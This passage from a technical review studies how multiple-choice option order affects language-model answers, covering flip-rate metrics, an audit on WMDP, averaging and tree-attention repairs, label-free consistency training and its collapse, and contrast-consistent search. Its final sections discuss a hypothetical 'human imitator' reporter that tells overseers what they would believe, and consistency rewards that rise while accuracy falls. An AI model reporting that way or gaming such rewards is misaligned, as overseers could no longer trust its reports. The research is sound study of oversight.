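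The pairwise flip rate and the entropy of the answers did almost as well as the flip rate on separate questions, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.94. The pooled letter imbalance reached only −0.76. Counting changed answers is therefore a better way to predict accuracy than measuring how unevenly the answers fall on the letters.

For accurate models, though, the correlation may follow almost entirely from arithmetic, because high accuracy limits how often a model can flip its answers. To see how much of the correlation this limit explains, Ok and colleagues divided each flip rate by the highest rate possible at that accuracy, shuffled these fractions among the results, and recalculated the correlation.

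| Results | Real correlation | Typical correlation after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | −0.74 | −0.76 |
| Four options, accuracy above 75% | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Four options, accuracy of 75% or less | −0.88 | 0.00 |

In the first two rows, the limit alone would produce the whole correlation. The flip rate can still help rank accurate models, but only if similar shares of their errors show up as flips. The shares aren't always similar. For example, the OpenAI Decisions API and d3-mini have equal accuracy but very different flip rates on MMLU-Pro.

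The 41 models also range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A measure can rank such a varied group well and still fail to separate close competitors, which is harder and more useful. For example, the two Llama models with a consistency rate of 76% would have tied on flip rate, despite a difference of almost ten points between them.

### Flagging doubtful answers: the audit of Jev

Agreement may be more useful for deciding which individual answers to check. In September 2026, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares tested this on the decision model Jev. Their paper, *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), covers 6,020 multiple-choice questions. They presented the answer options in all four cyclic orders for each question in the biology (1,273 questions) and computer security (1,987 questions) parts of WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that someone could misuse.

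Jev looked stable when judged by accuracy, which differed across the four orders by at most 0.8 points on the security questions and 1.3 points on the biology questions. But its flip rate was 37.4% on security and 10.6% on biology.

Jev can give different replies to identical requests, so the researchers also asked every question four times without changing anything. The answer changed on 9.2% of the security questions and 2.4% of the biology questions. This control uses as many calls as the order test, so the remaining 28.2 and 8.2 points in that test are due to the order. In a second experiment, they asked 500 questions from each part three times in every order and got a similar result. On security, 7.8% of answers changed when the order stayed the same and 37.8% changed between orders.

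Jev also favoured the first option, choosing it for 34.8% of the security questions although it was correct for only 26.6%. The preference was strongest when Jev's leading option had a probability below 0.5, and it disappeared when that probability was at least 0.9. Replacing the letters with neutral symbols did not weaken the preference, so it was mainly for the option's position.

Answers that flipped were wrong more often. In the published order, Jev was wrong on 62.5% of the security questions whose answers flipped and on 21.3% of the stable ones. Someone who rechecked only the flipped answers would look at 37% of the answers and find 64% of the errors.

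Unstable answers would be wrong more often than stable ones even if option order had no effect, so their higher error rate doesn't show that sensitivity to order causes the errors. For example, a model might answer every four-option question in four orders, with an independent 80% chance of being right each time and its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. The other three answers would all match the first 51% of the time when the first is right, but only 0.03% of the time when it is wrong. About 34% of the model's unstable answers would therefore be wrong in the first order, compared with almost none of its stable ones.

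Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares simulated a null model, which had Jev's accuracy and consistency but no preference for any position. They compared the ratio of the two error rates:

| Questions | Jev | Null model |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 2.93 | 5.43 |
| Biology | 4.64 | 10.03 |

Chance alone would have produced an even larger ratio than the real one, so the ratio is no evidence that position causes errors. For security, about 75% of the unstable answers and 14% of the stable ones would be wrong under the null model. Jev's stable answers were wrong more often than that, 21.3% of the time, probably because it repeats some mistakes in every order. The flag is still useful for checking answers, because errors are more common among unstable answers whatever the cause.

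### Is one probability as good as four orders?

A decision model gives a probability for its answer, which may flag likely errors as well as the flip test does. When the researchers set aside the 40% of security answers with the lowest leading probability, Jev was right on 78.9% of the rest. Setting aside the 37.4% that flipped instead gives 78.7% accuracy on the rest. The flip test takes four calls per question, while the probability takes one. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares call the two signals complementary, but these figures don't measure how much the flip test adds to the probability.

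The probability may also help identify some mistakes that reordering can't. Ok and colleagues used the gap between the two leading options to distinguish questions whose answers flipped from those whose answers stayed the same. The AUC was 0.88 when the stable answers were correct, but only 0.70 when they were wrong. This suggests that the gap is often smaller for stable mistakes than for stable correct answers.

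Using probabilities has two pitfalls. First, the "confidence" field in Jev's reply is the leading probability rescaled so that an even split over all the options counts as zero. On a four-option question, a probability of 0.5 appears as 0.33. Second, a cut-off that works for one kind of question may fail for another. When Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9, it was wrong 3.9% of the time on the biology questions and 7.5% of the time on the security questions. On a set of questions about research papers, it was wrong in 8 of 21 such cases.

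Testers often can't see a language model's probabilities, so they have to ask the same question repeatedly. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop. To confirm that "heat" is a model's most probable answer, we start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1.5 whenever the model answers "heat", and halve it whenever the model gives the main rival, "light". If "light" is at least as probable as "heat", the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 60 is at most 1 in 60. After 16 answers of "heat" and three of "light", the stake is 82.

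The full method combines several such bets and also rules out the possibility that an answer that hasn't yet appeared is more probable. It keeps the risk of a false certificate below a chosen level, such as 5%, no matter when the tester stops. If the tester draws a new random option order for each call, the certificate would cover the model's most probable answer across orders. But Ota and colleagues state that the certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

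### How a few labels help

A small labelled sample can replace most of these assumptions. How to choose the sample depends on whether the tester wants to rank models, estimate accuracy or flag doubtful answers.

To rank models without labels, the tester should give them the same questions in the same orders and trust only large differences. The ranking also requires that the models repeat their mistakes about equally often, which the tester can't check without labels. If some labels can be obtained, the tester can compare two models by labeling only the questions where their answers differ, because when they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. If two models give the same answer to 850 of 1,000 questions, the tester needs labels for only 150. If the first model is right on 80 of those and the second on 50, the first is 3 percentage points more accurate on the full set.

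Estimating accuracy is much harder for a label-free method, because it requires knowing the share of stable-wrong questions. For Llama-3 70B, the independence formula was off by about 30 points, which is hardly better than the 95% margin of error of about 31 points from ten randomly chosen labels. With 200 labels, the margin is at most 7 points, whatever kind of mistakes the model makes. The labelled questions have to be a random sample of the ones the tester cares about, since Jev's figures show how much the link between flips and errors varies between benchmarks.

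Flip tests can make such a sample slightly more efficient. The tester labels some questions whose answers stayed the same and some whose answers flipped, measures the accuracy in each group, and weights the results by group size. For Jev on the security questions, 200 labels split this way would give a margin of error of 6.1 points, compared with 6.7 for a simple random sample. This saves about one label in six but requires asking every question with its options in four different orders.

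To use flips as a flag, the tester only needs to know that errors are much more common among the flagged answers. Labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers would have been more than enough to show this for Jev, whose error rates were 62.5% for flagged answers and 21.3% for unflagged ones, with margins of about 9 and 8 points. It's important to check the unflagged answers too, because they contained 36% of Jev's errors in the security test.

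## Removing order effects by averaging or by design

A tester who has asked a question with its options in several orders can also combine the replies into one answer. Khan and colleagues give the example of a school science question about which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The options are flashlights and extra batteries; hats and sunscreen; raincoats and umbrellas; and insect spray and jackets. Qwen3-0.6B, with its weights rounded to four bits, answered A in all four cyclic orders, so it was right only once. But when the researchers averaged each option's probability over the four orders, the correct option, flashlights and extra batteries, had the highest average at 0.38, against 0.24 for the runner-up.

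To see why, suppose that an option's score is s(option) + b(place), where b is the model's preference for a place. In the cyclic orders, every option stands in every place once, so its average score is

s(option) + (b(A) + b(B) + b(C) + b(D))/4.

The second term is the same for every option, so it cancels and the comparison depends only on content. This cancellation is exact when averaging log-probabilities and approximate when averaging probabilities, as Khan and colleagues did here. A majority vote would have ended in a four-way tie, because each option won once. Over all their questions, though, averaging and voting were about equally accurate.

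### What averaging costs and what it leaves behind

Averaging over option orders takes one pass through the model per order. K options have K cyclic orders, and each pass processes all K options, so the work for a full cyclic average grows roughly with K². When Liu and colleagues gave a decision model 151 options, a single pass took 41 milliseconds and the full cyclic average took 4.8 seconds.

How much averaging over option orders improves accuracy depends on the model. For Qwen3-0.6B at full precision, averaging four orders raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8%, with 3.5 points of that gain coming from adding the second order. Hanna and Feng took a majority vote over four orders on MMLU and gained 2.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.3 for GPT-4.1 mini. Asking GPT-4.1 mini once and telling it to reason first gained 7.3 points.

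Cyclic averaging also doesn't make the answer fully independent of the order. The 24 orders of four options form six cycles, and a shuffle usually moves the list from one cycle to another, which can have a different average. When Huang and colleagues tested two open models on five datasets, one shuffle changed 18.6% of the answers from a single pass and 9.3% of those from cyclic averaging.

Averaging over all K! orders of the K options would remove the dependence on order, but it is impractical for long lists. Starting from a fixed arrangement, such as alphabetical order, takes less computation. Every shuffle then leads to the same requests and so to the same answer.

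Huang and colleagues use this idea in a method called Runoff:

1. Get a probability for each option by showing it to the model alone, as in their test with longer lists.
2. Keep the leading options that together hold at least 99% of the probability, and never fewer than three.
3. Rank these options by probability and average over the cyclic orders of that ranking.

The calculation does not use the original order. If four of 20 options survive step 2, the model reads 20 + 4² = 36 options instead of 400. On the two open models, Runoff changed no answers and was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a single pass and 70.3% for cyclic averaging. It did worst on MMLU-Pro, where step 2 more often discarded the correct option.

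### Dividing out the prior, or adding the reverse

PriDe avoids most of the extra passes by estimating the letter prior on a few questions and dividing it out of the model's probabilities on the rest. Ok and colleagues compared it with another low-compute method, which asks each question in one order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. The table shows average results for open models on benchmarks with at least three options. The letter gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across letters for the correct option.

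| Repair | Typical change in flip rate | Typical change in skew | Letter gap | Accuracy | Stable-wrong questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 16.7 points | | |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and reversal did about equally well on the letter gap, but PriDe hardly changed the number of flips, because 3.5% of the questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. This matters for ranking models, because without a repair, reordering the options made 15.4% of the pairs of models swap places on a benchmark. PriDe left that figure unchanged, while reversal lowered it to 10.6%.

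Reversal cancels only some letter preferences. It moves an option from A to D or from B to C, so the option receives the sum of the two preferences:

| Preference for A, B, C, D | Sum at A and D | Sum at B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0 | 0 | cancels |
| 3, −1, −1, −1 | 2 | −2 | the outer options keep an advantage |

Averaging over the original and reversed option orders removes a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but it turns a preference for A alone into a weaker preference for both A and D. On four-option benchmarks, about half of the models' letter preference remained on average.

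### Why averaging often helps, and when it can't

Averaging helps when the model favours the correct option overall but picks another in some orders. If it is right in three orders out of four, always using its most frequent answer raises its accuracy on the question from 75% to 100%. If it is right in one order and picks the same wrong option in the other three, doing this lowers its accuracy from 25% to zero.

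Both happened in the reversal experiment. About 15.9% of the questions stopped flipping, and 38.8% of those settled on a wrong option, which accounts for the 6.2-point rise in stable-wrong questions. If the whole gain in accuracy came from the questions that stopped flipping, the models answered them correctly about 44% of the time before the repair and 61% afterwards. For about nine in ten of the questions that became stable-wrong, the model had already chosen that wrong option more often than any other.

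So reversal reduced the number of errors, but it also turned some visible errors into ones that reordering can't reveal.

Averaging can't add information that the model lacks. Khan and colleagues show this by reducing the precision of the weights in Qwen3-0.6B to different degrees. With four-bit weights, the model strongly favoured A, but its outputs still carried some information about the options, and averaging raised its accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8%. With three-bit weights, its answers were guesses, and averaging raised its accuracy only from 25.4% to 26.0%.

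### Hiding the options from one another

A developer who can change the model's attention can remove the effect of order in a single pass. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, introduced a method called *set-based prompting*, which changes both the attention mask and the positions. They illustrate it with the words "the aptly quick light reddy brown fox", in which "aptly quick" and "light reddy brown" play the part of two options:

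| Word | Position | Words it can take in |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | the |
| aptly | 2 | the, aptly |
| quick | 3 | the, aptly, quick |
| light | 2 | the, light |
| reddy | 3 | the, light, reddy |
| brown | 4 | the, light, reddy, brown |
| fox | 5 | all seven |

Both phrases start at position 2, and neither can attend to the other. Swapping them leaves every row of the table the same, so every word gets the same vector as before. The word "fox" comes after both phrases and attends to everything, but attention sums the words' contributions, and a sum doesn't depend on order. The same holds in every later layer, so the output can't change.

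This design, in which the options branch off from a shared question, is also called *tree attention*. The guarantee holds only if the text inside each branch stays the same. If the option "heat" is labelled A in one order and D in another, its text has changed, and the answer may change too. Decision models avoid this problem if they score the options directly, without letters.

Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, tested whether a model needs both changes by training versions of Gemma 3 1B as decision models:

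| Options hidden from one another | Shared positions | Flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 8.30% | 84.4% |
| yes | no | 3.82% | not given |
| no | yes | 12.16% | 79.6% |
| yes | yes | 0.11% | 84.7% |

Hiding the options removed about half of the flips. Sharing positions without hiding the options made things worse, perhaps because the model had trouble telling which words belonged together. The last few flips may come from rounding. When the options move, the computer adds the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny difference in the result can decide a near tie. Liu and colleagues found such flips in at most 0.06% of pairs of orders, and in none when they used more precise arithmetic.

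*Set-LLM* (2025) reaches the same goal in four steps. It sets all positions to zero, replaces the causal mask with one that lets the words of the prompt attend to each other, and then adds positions and a mask designed for sets. The first two steps guarantee invariance, but they also erase the order of the words within an option, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be identical to the model. The positions added in the third step restore that order.

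### Eight repairs on one model

Liu and colleagues trained a decision model from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, applied eight different repairs to it, and tested them on seven datasets. The worst-case loss is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, both computed over n orders for a question with n options. The last column gives the median time per question for questions with 151 options.

| Repair | Average accuracy | Worst-case loss | Time |
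|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 41 ms |
| PriDe, applied to places | 67.9% | 12.5 | one pass |
| A separate temperature for each place | 68.0% | 10.4 | one pass |
| Training twice on the data, with new orders | 68.6% | 9.8 | one pass |
| Averaging eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 268 ms |
| Averaging the cyclic orders | not run on all seven | | 4,785 ms |
| Runoff | 68.5% | 0 | 2,768 ms |
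| Reading each option without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 170 ms |
| Tree attention, trained in | 67.9% | 0 | 44 ms |
| Tree attention, added afterwards | 66.8% | 0 | 44 ms |

On the three datasets unlike the training data, cyclic averaging reduced the worst-case loss from 12.4 to 5.0 points and raised average accuracy by one point.

PriDe probably did poorly for two reasons. On the dataset with 151 options, it had to estimate 151 preferences from only ten questions, and the loss rose from 10.7 to 16.9 points. It didn't help on MMLU either, where it had more questions and only four places. The researchers conclude that most of the model's order sensitivity differs from question to question, so no single correction can remove it. They had also trained the model on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the places, which probably left less general preference to correct. PriDe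 may do better on a model with a strong preference for one letter.

Training on shuffled options helped only slightly, because the extra rounds of training made the model worse on unfamiliar data and cancelled most of the benefit. Four rounds with new orders gave a loss of 9.5 points, compared with 14.2 for four rounds in the same order.

Tree attention was the best overall choice. Training the model with it from the start removed the order sensitivity without lowering average accuracy. Adding it afterwards lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, presumably because the model had not been trained on this arrangement. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) addresses that mismatch by training an existing model further on set-based prompts.

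But it made each training step about 20% longer and, on long documents, raised the median time per question from 413 to 598 milliseconds. It also requires access to the model's internals, so customers who use a closed model through a provider's servers still have to average over different orders. The comparison covers only one base model and one training recipe, but Amit's results are in the same direction. With hidden options and shared positions, accuracy on familiar data rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points on three base models.

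### Options that have to be compared

Scoring each option without showing the model the others is risky when the right answer depends on comparing them. When Hanna and Feng's method did this on the 78 MMLU questions with options such as "all of the above", GPT-4.1 mini got 53.8% right, compared with 75.6% when it saw the whole list, and the other three models lost 12 to 23 points. The method can also produce ties. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct option and a wrong one the same top score on 21.2% of all the MMLU questions, so whether its answer was right depended on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

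Comparison also matters for ordinary questions. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the scores from step 1 of Runoff alone were right 63.3% of the time. Comparing the leading options side by side raised this to 69.0%.

How much accuracy a design loses depends on which parts of the prompt it hides from each other. Reading each option without the question hurt accuracy especially when the question contained a negation. When asked which item does *not* belong to the family of electromagnetic waves, such a model chose X-rays instead of sound. Its accuracy on 205 negated questions was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the unrepaired model and 68.1% for tree attention. In tree attention, every option can attend to the question, and the final token can attend to all the options. Amit's version allows less comparison because it scores each option from its own branch and compares the options only when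 it converts the scores to probabilities. He warns that ordinary attention can do better when the correct choice depends on an explicit comparison.

Averaging over option orders lets the model compare all the options, but if one option says "both A and B", reordering can change what that option means, so the average mixes answers to different questions.

### What the check can show after a repair

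A system that is invariant by construction passes the reordering check however inaccurate its answers are. For example, if the options were sorted alphabetically before asking, a model that always answers A would always pick the alphabetically first option, so its choice would stay the same however the options were originally ordered.

Among the repairs with no worst-case loss in Liu and colleagues' comparison, average accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 68.5%, a difference that can't be detected by checking whether answers change with option order.

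Removing order effects takes away a source of evidence for people who oversee a model without an answer key. Flips put a lower limit on the model's error rate and mark doubtful answers for review. Without them, the lower limit is zero and no answers are marked, even if most are wrong. A report of zero flips is therefore uninformative unless it also states whether the developers built the invariance in.

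Overseers who average can keep some of this evidence by storing the individual replies. Khan and colleagues used the share of orders that agreed with the averaged answer to separate right answers from wrong ones, and got an AUC of 0.70 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.80 for Qwen3-1.7B. The averaged probabilities also reflect the disagreement. In a single order, Qwen3-0.6B gave its answers an average probability of 68% but was right only 49% of the time. After averaging, the probability was 58% and the accuracy was 55%. Tree attention produces no individual replies to store, although its probabilities may still reflect uncertainty.

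Reordering is still a useful test of the software. If a system with tree attention changes many more answers than rounding can explain, the model is still receiving some information about the order, as it did in Amit's version without shared positions.

To learn what the model knows, the tester has to use changes that the developers did not design for. Huang and colleagues note that Runoff doesn't correct a preference for certain option names, so renaming the options could still expose errors. Rewording the question could also expose them, as could editing it so that a different option becomes correct, for example by changing "gives off" to "takes in" in the radiator question.

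## Training models to agree with themselves without labels

Developers can also use this check in training, rewarding a model when its answers agree across irrelevant changes and penalising it when they don't. The trained model still answers each question in a single pass, which takes less compute than averaging its answers over several versions of the question. The training needs no answer key, so a model could in principle keep learning from questions that nobody can answer. However, it may learn to be consistent without becoming more accurate.

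### A loss that a useless model can minimise

Let pₖ(x) be the probability that the model gives to the content of option k. A simple *consistency loss* is

L = Σₖ (pₖ(x) − pₖ(Tx))².

If a model gives heat 90% and light 10% in one order, and heat 60% and light 40% in another, the loss is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Training reduces the loss by moving the two sets of probabilities closer together.

However, the loss is also zero for a model that answers yes to every yes-or-no question, or assigns 25% to each of four options. Ten four-option questions have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sets of fixed answers. Every set has zero loss, but only one is entirely correct.

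Developers can add something to the loss to prevent this:

- A *confidence term* penalises evenly spread probabilities. It rules out 25% for every option, but not a confident yes to everything.
- A *labelled part* adds the model's error on some questions with known answers. A constant answer does badly on those.
- A *fixed reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the original, adds a penalty for moving away from its answers. A constant answer becomes expensive because the original didn't give it, but the penalty also protects the original's mistakes.

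Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave the reorderable parts of each input shared positions, which made three models more consistent but less accurate. They then trained each altered model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of the original gave in the published order, using no true answers and no reward for agreement. The share of questions answered correctly in every order was 1.95 to 4.20 points higher than after ordinary training on true answers.

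### Permutation-aware GRPO still needs labels

GRPO is a common method of reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues changed GRPO to compare each score with the average across all five orders of a question, rather than within one order, and added a reward for agreement. For multiple-choice questions, an answer earns +1 if it matches the most frequent answer across the orders and −1 otherwise.

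The method isn't label-free, because an answer also earns +1 if it matches the answer key and −1 if it doesn't. Apart from small adjustments for length and format, the rewards add up like this:

| Answer | Correctness | Agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and most frequent | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Right but not most frequent | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong but most frequent | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong and not most frequent | −1 | −1 | −2 |

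When the most frequent answer is wrong, the two rewards cancel, so the right answer earns no more than the wrong one. If agreement counted double, the wrong answer would earn more. With this weighting, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks fell by only 0.6 to 1.5 points, probably because the most frequent answer was usually right.

The next table gives results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It lists accuracy first, then the average share of the 24 option orders in which the model gives its most frequent answer.

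| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3%, 40.0% | 29.5%, 55.6% | 32.1%, 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5%, 48.2% | 40.4%, 63.2% | 42.3%, 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.4%, 59.9% | 53.2%, 74.3% | 54.1%, 75.1% |

Ordinary training on correct answers raised consistency by about 15 points for each model. The permutation-aware version added 0.9 to 2.6 points of accuracy and 0.8 to 9.2 points of consistency, so most of the improvement came from the labels.

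### Majority votes as rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, dropped the labels altogether. Their method samples 64 answers to the same question, treats the most frequent one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. It uses the repeat control as a training signal, although a developer could equally well collect the votes from different option orders. They trained each model on a benchmark's own questions, without the answers, and then measured its accuracy on them:

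| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did when the researchers trained it on the true answers.

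This worked even when the vote was usually wrong. On AIME, the most frequent answer was right for only 37% of the questions at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards matched what a true answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 12, and in ten attempts a model answers 7 three times, 12 once, and six other numbers once each. The vote picks 7, but the six other wrong answers still get no reward, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

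The high figure makes the method look a little better than it is, because the only answer that earns a reward in this example is wrong. Lucky hits should also be rarer with four options, because wrong answers are more likely to match each other. That may be one reason for the small gains on GPQA, the only multiple-choice benchmark of the three.

Some of the gain on mathematics probably came from tidier answers rather than better reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, so its main difficulty can't have been a lack of mathematical ability. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its replies to them were 73% shorter.

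A majority vote can go wrong in two ways, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The sample may miss the model's most probable answer, or that answer may be wrong. Drawing more samples fixes only the first problem. In the second case, each round of training makes the wrong answer more likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to prevent this by checking answers with an external tool.

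### Agreement can rise while accuracy collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how the cycle runs. In an idealised round of training, the probability p of the most frequent answer becomes

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly a penalty holds the model near its starting point. In other words, the odds of that answer grow by the same factor every round. If the factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and 84%, whether or not it is right.

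They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred.

A larger experiment compared five label-free rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first and later fell with all five. Even with the most stable settings found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The reward for agreeing with the majority kept rising while accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only agreement would have missed the decline.

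After 600 steps, the model was stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but had collapsed when trained on 512 or more. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's initial majority votes were wrong, and training on them still improved its accuracy on other problems. The model can't have learned the right answers to the training problems, so the benefit must have come from something more general, such as the format of the answers.

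Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why many problems can be worse than few. Take problems with two possible answers, and let the model answer each three times per round. If p is now the probability of the answer it prefers, the average push towards that answer is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is zero at 50%, largest at about 79%, and zero again at 100%. Below 79%, then, nudging an answer upwards makes the next push stronger. The collapse develops as follows:

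1. Half of the problems lean towards yes and half towards no, so their pushes on any parameter they share cancel out.
2. Chance moves a shared parameter slightly towards yes.
3. The push grows on the problems that lean towards yes and shrinks on the others, so the shared parameter moves further the same way.
4. Each problem's own parameters receive only 1/N of the training, where N is the number of problems. With many problems they settle slowly, and the shared parameter has time to turn every answer into yes.

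In Ding's simulations, collapse sets in at roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² ln(F*/F₀)),

where λ measures how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer, F* is the largest push and F₀ the push at the start. With λ = 0.1 and a model that starts out 62% sure, this gives about 500 problems. With λ = 0.2 it gives about 125. If the model starts out more than 79% sure of its answers, the simple theory predicts no collapse at all.

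When Ding removed the shared direction from a small transformer, the collapse disappeared, and restoring the direction brought it back. Rewarding the model for using both answers equally often stopped the drift towards a single answer, but the model's answers to different problems then drifted together in another pattern, and accuracy still suffered.

For multiple-choice questions, a preference for the letter A is an obvious candidate for such a shared direction. Counting votes by the content of the option, across the cyclic orders, should keep that preference from deciding the vote, but it wouldn't stop a shared preference for something else, such as the longest option.

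### Contrast-consistent search

An earlier method left the model unchanged and looked for a consistent signal inside it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows even when its replies are false. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
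2. Record the model's internal vector for each version.
3. Subtract the average "yes" vector and the average "no" vector, so that the difference between the two words doesn't dominate.
4. Train a probe to turn the vectors into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two versions are true.

The probe has no labels. It minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part requires the two probabilities to add up to one, which a probe could satisfy by always returning 0.5. The second part is a confidence term, which adds 0.25 to the loss for that probe but only 0.01 for one that returns 0.9 and 0.1.

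Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of one model's replies from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". The researchers scored both possibilities and reported the better score, which uses a little information from the labels.

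### Why consistency doesn't single out the truth

CCS relied on the idea that few things inside a model other than truth would be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss offers no such guarantee:

1. Choose any feature h that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters.
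2. Let the probe return p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.
3. The first part of the loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0.
4. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the second part is 0 too.
5. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers follow h.

A probe for truth can't have a loss below zero. A second theorem extends the result to probes with a loss above zero. With a slightly corrected loss, you can reverse any probe's answers to whichever questions you like without changing its loss.

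The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. For instance, a simple probe may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues tested which probes training finds by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the CCS probes learned to tell banana from shed, and accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%. In a more realistic test, the researchers added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

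CCS also agreed closely with a standard method that finds the largest differences between the vectors and ignores consistency. Both methods seem to pick up whatever feature is most prominent. That feature is sometimes truth, but the methods don't find it because of the consistency condition.

### The honest reporter and the human imitator

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a harder case than removing random words from a prompt. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, and the system's internal state reflects the theft. Training the system to answer questions could produce an honest reporter, which gives answers that match its internal state, or a human imitator, which gives the answers a person watching the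 camera would believe.

| Question | Honest reporter | Human imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | no | yes |
| Is the diamond missing? | yes | no |
| Where is it? (A) in the vault (B) elsewhere | B | A |
| Where is it? (A) elsewhere (B) in the vault | A | B |

Both reporters pass the negation and reordering checks, so those checks can't distinguish them. Labels from people don't help either, because the two reporters give the same answers when people can see what happened, and the labels favour the imitator when the picture fools people.

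People contradict themselves, so a model that imitated them exactly would fail some consistency checks. But training for consistency could remove those contradictions without correcting the false beliefs the model imitates.

Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future methods too, including ones with more consistency conditions. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. Their Alice experiment fits this argument but doesn't prove it because, as they point out, the probes might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

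### What pretraining adds

The best reply is that consistency doesn't have to select the truth alone. *Internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), the method behind *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for a set of labels with a high value of

U = αP − I.

Here, I is the number of contradictions, α is a weight, and P measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. To compute P, for each example, the method shows the model all the other labelled examples and takes the log-probability of that example's label, then sums the results.

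Two pairs of claims illustrate this. In the first pair, one claim is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is the reverse. The second pair makes the same comparison between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four sets of labels are consistent. Of these four, pretraining makes one much more natural to the model, the set in which honesty and correct code are both more harmless.

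The researchers trained or prompted Llama models with the resulting labels and compared them with CCS and with real labels:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to an arithmetic problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, where many people are mistaken? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

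In the last row, the real labels came from one annotator per example, while the test used a majority of four.

Without the rule against contradictions, ICM did only moderately worse on the second task. On the third, it nearly always gave every example the same label. So the rule mainly prevents this trivial solution, and most of the useful information comes from the pretrained model.

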